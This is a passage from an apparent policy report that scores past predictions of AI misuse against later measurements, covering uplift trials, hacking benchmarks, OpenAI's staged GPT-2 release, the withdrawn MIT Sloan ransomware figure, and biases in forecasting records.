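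Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can decide how much detail each audience should get, rather than choosing between full openness and secrecy. The practitioners suggested tiered access to sensitive details, and advisory boards that include national security experts for studies of bioterrorism.

A small group of checkers may be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a study contains a serious error that each independent checker has a 30% chance of noticing, and each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking the details.

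| People with access | Chance that somebody finds the error | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 39% |

Increasing the number of checkers from three to ten greatly improves the checking, but a further increase to 50 mostly adds risk. The calculation assumes that the checkers work independently and have different blind spots. If a developer chooses ten people who think like its own staff, they may all miss the same error.

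Researchers also need permission to report what they find. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but getting one depends on the researchers' bargaining power. A group that relies on a developer for model access may not be able to insist on such a contract.

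## How often threats proved overstated or understated

Enough results are public to compare some predictions about AI misuse with later measurements. The comparison needs a standard set in advance, because almost any warning can look right or wrong if the judge picks the standard after seeing the results.

In this report, a threat counts as overstated if the later measurement fell short of a dated, specific prediction by more than the measurement's margin of error. It counts as understated if the measurement exceeded the prediction by more than that margin, or if the event came earlier than predicted. It counts as unsettled if the prediction was too vague to check or the test was inconclusive.

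A trial can show that a threat was overstated or understated only if someone had predicted how much AI would help. Without a prediction, there is nothing to compare the result with, whether the trial finds uplift or no significant gain.

### Ten cases

| Case | Prediction | Test | Result | Verdict | Period tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory help for novices | 27% of novices with AI would complete three core tasks | Randomized trial | 5.2% did | Overstated | Mid-2025 |
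| Expert-level virology score | Most forecasters expected AI to match a top team only after 2030 | Benchmark | AI matched it by April 2025 | Understated | Early 2025 |
| Score on hacking challenges | A survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 | Benchmark | 20 percentage points above the forecast | Understated | End of 2025 |
| Autonomous hacking | The length of tasks AI can do would double every eight months | Timed hacking tasks | It doubled in under five months | Understated | Early 2026 |
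| Election deepfakes | AI fakes were a rising threat to elections (no amount given) | Count of known cases | 39 of 78 were deceptive | Unsettled | 2024 |
| Personalised persuasion | Personal details would make AI much more persuasive (no amount given) | Randomized experiments | They added 0.43 points out of 100 | Unsettled | 2025 |
| Radiological planning | AI might help people plan attacks (no amount given) | Randomized trial | Material uplift, which retraining removed | Unsettled | Published 2026 |
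| Biological attack planning | Chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible (no date given) | Trial with 12 main teams | No significant difference | Unsettled | 2023 |
| GPT-2 | The model could produce fake news, spam and impersonation (no date or amount given) | Monitoring of online forums | Talk of misuse, but no strong evidence of it | Unsettled | 2019 |
| AI-driven ransomware | AI drove about 80% of attacks | None that could tell | The publisher withdrew the figure | Unsettled | 2023–24 |

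The table lists one overstated threat, three understated and six unsettled. In five of the six unsettled cases, the prediction had no date or no amount, so no test could have settled it. For instance, Defense One (2024) reported that American national security officials had been warning for months about AI disinformation in elections. A warning of a rising threat doesn't specify how many fakes or changed votes would prove it right.

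A looser rule for what counts as overstated would reverse the result. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated could call the fears about GPT-2, election deepfakes and personal targeting overstated, because researchers who looked for the feared effects found little of them. Counting those three and the withdrawn ransomware figure would give five overstated threats and three understated ones.

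### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but did not release the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a model in stages, doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted", MIT Technology Review reported.

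OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and looked for misuse during that time. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the company watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They divided possible attackers into three groups: people with few skills or resources, people with enough programming skill to build a malicious tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments.

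Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone had started to write the necessary software. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from the two less capable groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought", but they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

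Tests of GPT-2's text were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the next largest at 6.72, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. When it did, the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" (*GPT-2 1.5B release*).

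OpenAI's monitoring was a weak test of its warning because most people did not have the full GPT-2 model at the time. OpenAI may have found little misuse partly because it had withheld the model. It had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own versions, but they were unlikely to include the spammers it was worried about. Once anybody could run GPT-2 on their own computer, OpenAI could no longer see what they did with it.

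OpenAI could observe misuse of its next model, GPT-3, more directly because people used it through the company's own service. By March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse it, according to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Their purposes were often things like advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies, rather than the political disinformation that OpenAI had prepared for. The company had also limited the length of the model's answers to prevent long fake articles, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations of its rules.

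Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later at Anthropic, reviewed the episode in the newsletter *Import AI* five years after the announcement. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly later, with much better models, and with less serious effects so far than the company had expected. OpenAI had imagined what an attacker as skilled as itself might do, but few such attackers exist. In Clark's view, misuse spread only after companies offered AI tools that anyone could use.

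Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 backfired because it provoked other researchers into building and releasing similar models. Nobody can check what they would have done if GPT-2 had not been withheld. But the delay could not have kept such models scarce for long. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, estimated that a comparable model cost around $20 to train.

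Anyone checking the warning in late 2019 would have found almost no misuse. However, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs that the writer was not a native speaker. Clark's admission that the company had expected trouble sooner is good evidence that it misjudged the timing, but the original announcement gave no date to check the warning against.

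### The ransomware figure that MIT withdrew

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The research group, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, wrote in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) that the researchers had been "able to determine" the figure.

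The paper did not examine whether each attack used AI. It classed certain criminal groups as "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups, which came to 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%. The 2,272 attacks match the total for the eight groups in the paper's list. The largest group, LockBit, accounted for 815, so reclassifying LockBit alone would have reduced the figure to 52%.

The method can greatly overestimate AI's role in attacks. If the eight groups had used AI in one attack out of ten and nobody else had used it, AI would have played a part in about 8% of attacks, but the researchers would still have reported 80.83%.

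The evidence that the groups used AI was also poor. For the group Akira, the paper cited an article whose title described the group as poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

Later in 2025, security researchers criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized Anthropic's espionage report, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*, 2025). Beaumont tracked many of the groups himself and said it was untrue that almost all the major ones used AI. He thought the paper resembled marketing more than science, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

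MIT Sloan removed the paper, posted a note saying it was being updated, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel, the lead author, told critics that the paper's main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. Researchers who still had to find a way to measure it could not already have known that the share was 80%.

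The bad estimate was withdrawn, but no better one replaced it. Beaumont's knowledge of the groups is a strong reason to think the true share was far lower, but he did not publish a count either, so the case remains unsettled under the rule.

### Why the count is not an error rate

The table has too few settled cases to show how often testable warnings understate the danger. Three of the four did, but even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 19% to 99%. The cases are also not independent, since two of the three understated ones concern hacking, and the same rapid progress explains both.

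The cases are also not a random sample. The ransomware paper is in the table because its withdrawal made the news, and a sound estimate of the same quantity would have attracted less attention. Suppose 300 of 1,000 predictions turn out to be badly exaggerated. If half of those become famous, but only a tenth of the other 700 do, a list of famous predictions will contain 150 exaggerated ones and 70 others. About 68% of the list will be exaggerated, although the true rate is 30%.

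Nobody appears to have published a systematic tally of predictions about AI misuse. The nearest equivalent is AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which covers predictions about AI in general. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and judged one of them correct. In the other four, such as the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, the forecaster had expected too much. But the site deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", which are rarely predictions of modest progress.

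Secret tests also distort the record. If the withheld results are mostly alarming, the public cases make AI look less dangerous than the full set would.

A verdict also applies only to the models tested. The laboratory forecast was too high for the models of mid-2025, but a repeat of the trial might find the same 27% about right for later ones. Understated threats don't become overstated as models improve, because they still arrived earlier than predicted. A table like this one will therefore tend to lose overstated verdicts over time, unless people keep making new predictions that are too high.

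Finally, a warning can prompt the defences that make it look wrong. If a bank predicts 1,000 AI-assisted frauds, adds new checks and then suffers only 300, the prediction was too high, but there might have been 1,000 without the checks. Forecasters can avoid this by stating what they expect if nobody adds safeguards, as Righetti did for epidemics. But if somebody does add safeguards, nobody can observe the forecast outcome.

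### Whether capability comes early and harm comes late

All three understated threats in the table concern what AI can do by itself, while the one overstated threat, tested in a trial with people, concerns how much AI helps them. This pattern is only weak evidence for the popular view that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do but overestimate how soon it will cause harm, because only four cases are settled. If one of the four were picked at random to be the overstated one, there would be a one in four chance of picking the trial with people.

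There is much more evidence for the first half of this view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Problems was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years.

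Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated range, and two were much too slow. Todd attributes the errors to assuming that a recent acceleration might not last and to treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as trivial, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

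Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual score. The forecasts for most of the other tests were also close. They were least accurate for Cybench, the set of hacking challenges in the table, which tests the skill most relevant to misuse.

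Forecasters' usual error was to expect too little progress, but those who started from an aggressive scenario expected too much. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, described extremely rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

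Todd's article provides almost no evidence for the second half of the view, because it scores no forecasts of fraud, attacks or other misuse. The closest forecasts it scores are about the economy. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, so they did not overestimate how fast AI would change the economy as a whole.

Forecasters underestimated how fast people would adopt AI. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. If criminals adopt AI as readily as businesses do, some harms could arrive sooner than forecasters expect. But criminals may be slower because they have to avoid detection and can't always use the best models.

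The best evidence that people overestimate how quickly harm will occur is a single case, Clark's account of GPT-2. The laboratory forecast was too high, but it was about volunteers' skill, and no one in the trial was trying to cause harm.

Underestimates of AI test scores and overestimates of harm may also come from different people. Forecasts of test scores usually come from panels whose members give a number for every question, whether or not it worries them, while warnings of harm often come from officials and developers who speak up because they are worried. If the panels underestimate scores and the people who issue warnings overestimate harm, the record will show both errors even if no individual makes both. The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to distinguishing this explanation from the view that the same people make both errors, because its panels expected AI to reach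 a virology score later than it did and novices to be more successful than researchers observed.

The institute's forecasts of 2026 cybercrime losses will be a more direct test. If the FBI reports losses well above even the forecast for rapid AI progress, the experts will have underestimated this harm too.
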